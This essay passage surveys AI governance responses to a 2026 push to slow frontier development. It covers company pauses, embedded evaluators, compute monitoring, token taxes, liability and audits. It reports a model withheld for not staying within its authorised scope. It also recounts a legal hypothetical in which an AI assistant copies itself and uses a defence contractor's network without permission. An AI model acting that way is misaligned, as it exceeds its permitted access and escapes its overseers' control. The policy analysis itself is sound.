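In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

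But these were insiders, and Christiano was writing about the general public. They also asked only for the option of slowing down. One signatory, Dean Ball, wrote in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for companies to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needed time to keep up with AI's capabilities. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with almost the same access as employees, to check whether it followed its own safety rules.

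Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised the same that day (Financial Express, *We must slow the pace*, 2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, agreed with Amodei but added that research itself was unlikely to slow. *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (Outlook India) reports that Musk suggested companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would do little about one of Amodei's main worries, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

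Actual pauses put companies at a greater disadvantage. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and later said that this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also said it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. That month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

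Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, although smaller research projects continued. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January.

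It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by doing this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that outsiders never saw the original schedule and that the company released two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The article still argues that something was delayed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay to investors in October, when a false statement would have carried legal risk.

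Google didn't visibly follow. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But these releases are weak evidence about Google's current pace, because it had probably trained the models some time earlier.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, along with further talks. Neither agreement, as announced, limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

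| Step | Who bore a cost | Whether rivals matched it | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody yet | Staff at several companies signed | Still a request |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, in secrecy and staff time | OpenAI did, the same day | Started, with less access than promised |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI couldn't tell | Intended as temporary |
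| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, in lost or delayed sales | Anthropic later held back some models, but Google released four | OpenAI abandoned the October date |
| White House accord | Signatories, but probably not much | Six companies signed | Voluntary, so companies can ignore it |
| US–China channel and talks | Neither country | Both take part | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | Google kept releasing models | Until January at the earliest |

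Rivals acted together only on steps that involved little sacrifice, while companies took the harder steps alone and could end them whenever they chose. This partly supports Christiano, but nobody slowed down long enough to show whether a careful company or country would fall behind. The pauses count against the strongest form of Critch's claim, since leading companies accepted some delay without proof that others would do the same.

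### What an agreement would need

An agreement removes competitive pressure only if each member can slow down without falling behind. Members must be able to tell whether the others are complying, they must lose more than they gain by breaking the agreement, and outsiders must not be able to overtake them. Anthropic has named some of these conditions. Scientific American reported that the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles. Anthropic said the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told the magazine he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

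Compliance with an agreement to slow down is hard to verify because a training run is activity inside a data centre, which inspectors can't count as they can missiles. Evaluators embedded in a company could look at its plans and records. Anthropic has begun working with some, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies aren't giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Countries would have even more reason to refuse foreign inspectors.

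Companies could also publish a common measure of capability. A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's. They suggested defining the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors score lower.

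OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal code, so outsiders can't check the results. A limit on perplexity would also be a proxy like those in Christiano's stories, because a company could make its models more capable without changing the score.

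A third approach is to monitor the computers used for AI. Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use, and whether they use it to train models or run them. An inspector could use these records to check that a customer had really delayed a training run, but a developer with its own data centres would be reporting on itself. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training. They would also have to track who owns the chips, so that nobody could train a model on hidden ones.

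These methods and proposals are partial. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of AI development deliberately.

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also struggle to punish a cheater. Their only response may be to speed up again, which ends the slowdown for everyone. A law can fine the cheater or block its model while the rest stay slow. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and be able to stop their training or release. OpenAI wants standards that don't leave cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage", as Mint reported in *People must remain in control of future*, but its plan doesn't name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

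In November, Amodei proposed a speed limit under which companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days, except for safety work. How long members of such an agreement could hold off an outsider depends partly on their lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

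Suppose American companies lead a Chinese rival by nine months and normally take 120 days to develop each generation of models. With a 60-day wait, a generation takes 180 days, so they progress at two thirds of their former speed. The rival, still at full speed, gains one month on them every three months and catches up after 27 months. With a 14-day wait, the Americans lose only about a tenth of their speed, and the lead lasts about seven years.

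The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies could continue their research with older models during the wait. A rival that mainly copied American models would slow down too. But one that stole a finished model could catch up at once, so better security can make a slowdown last longer. A country with a lead could therefore slow down modestly for a few years, though not halt indefinitely, without the rapid decline that Christiano predicted.

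Even reliable inspections might not persuade everyone to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. An agreement that China verifiably kept would address only the first of these reasons. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined.

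### Taxes, liability and audits

Other proposals target later steps in the loss of human control rather than the race itself. Token taxes are meant to protect people's economic and political leverage. Irwin and colleagues propose a point-of-sale surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes. At a 10 percent rate, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Countries would collect the tax where people use the AI, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its profits abroad.

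Cloud companies would check the number of tokens, since AI companies could misreport it. If that check failed, the cloud company would apply a rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would inspect the model's operation directly. It would then tell the government how much tax was owed. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge objections that the tax could discourage innovation, that countries with leading AI companies could block it, and that a tax on computation might work better.

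Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI services that one business sells to another from the token tax, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI agents would pay no token tax on them, so the tax would give it little reason to keep the clerks. The government would get some revenue, but the government would depend on AI companies instead of workers, much as an oil state depends on its wells. Irwin and colleagues want the law in place before governments lose their reason to care about citizens, but an early law doesn't guarantee that later governments will spend the money on citizens.

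Legal liability encourages supervision of AI systems by making someone pay for the harm they cause. The first difficulty is identifying who is responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI finds that the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and every company involved denies responsibility.

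One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every legally valid action would carry a digital certificate, so a court could trace it to the A-corp and its human owners. Because the AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, they would avoid causing harm that led to damages and wouldn't share control with systems that had different goals.

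An A-corp would make AI agents easier to hold responsible, but it closely resembles the firms in Critch's Production Web, where even board members couldn't tell whether their companies were serving people. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money, so the survivors would be good at keeping and using resources, whether or not that helped people. They discuss gradual disempowerment as an objection to their plan.

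Liability is also weak against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. If people lose influence gradually while goods get cheaper, there may be no injury anyone can sue over. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting regulation in addition to liability, without shielding companies from lawsuits just because they follow the rules.

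Audits could find problems before anyone is hurt. Amodei proposes independent testing and reviews of companies' risk assessments, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for mandatory audits. The main objection is that a company can satisfy an auditor without becoming safer. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already has one safety document for California's AI law and another that it treats as its real policy. An auditor who could stop a training run would have more influence, but would need to understand the system well enough to use that power sensibly.

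Critch's own proposal acts on the first link, so it addresses the cause most directly. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he calls for new, more cooperative and less competitive ways for companies and countries to deal with each other. He wants researchers to work out how much competitive pressure each industry can tolerate, and what would convince those involved that a new arrangement was an improvement. This is a research programme and not yet a plan. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

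### Who gains from a slowdown

Rules that slow AI down can concentrate power. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to Amodei's plan on these grounds. He argued that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complained that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length without saying anything about how to control the officials who could switch it off.

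Depending on their design, rules can favor either the leading companies or their smaller competitors. An audit that costs $50 million takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion but half the revenue at one that earns $100 million, so a fixed cost like this protects the leaders. A waiting period that applies only to models more capable than any before it can help smaller companies catch up, because they can keep working while the leaders wait.

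Helping smaller companies catch up may not make anyone safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader takes fewer precautions when its nearest rival is close behind. A rule that narrows the gap could therefore spread power more widely but make the race more dangerous, unless it also slows the companies that catch up.

Voluntary restraint can favour less careful companies, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause. Binding rules avoid this problem within one country, but they can't stop a careless company abroad without chip controls or an agreement with that company's government.

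### If people are less competent than the stories assume

Most of the stories so far involve reasonably capable people whom competition forces into bad choices. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026) argues that companies and governments may be much less competent than that, and could lose control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) through ordinary mistakes, without pressure from rivals.

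The Hugging Face attack in July gives this some support, since OpenAI had mistakenly given many of its agents impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart. Competition may have contributed by leaving less time for checks. But if carelessness was the main cause, a company without rivals could make the same mistakes, and an agreement to slow down would help only if the company used the extra time to become more careful.

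Incompetence could also make the feedback that Jedlička describes more likely, because careless companies would probably have visible accidents while their systems were still weak enough to stop. But politicians might respond badly, for example by restricting the product in the news and ignoring the research that produced it.

The same fallible people would have to run any agreement. Suppose five companies try to keep one, and each has a 5 percent chance every year of breaking it by accident. The chance that none of them breaks it in five years is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent. If the others responded to the first breach by racing again, the agreement would probably collapse even though nobody had cheated. Smaller penalties would let it survive honest mistakes, but they would also tempt companies to cheat and call it an accident. Inspectors would therefore need enough access to distinguish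 accidents from cheating.
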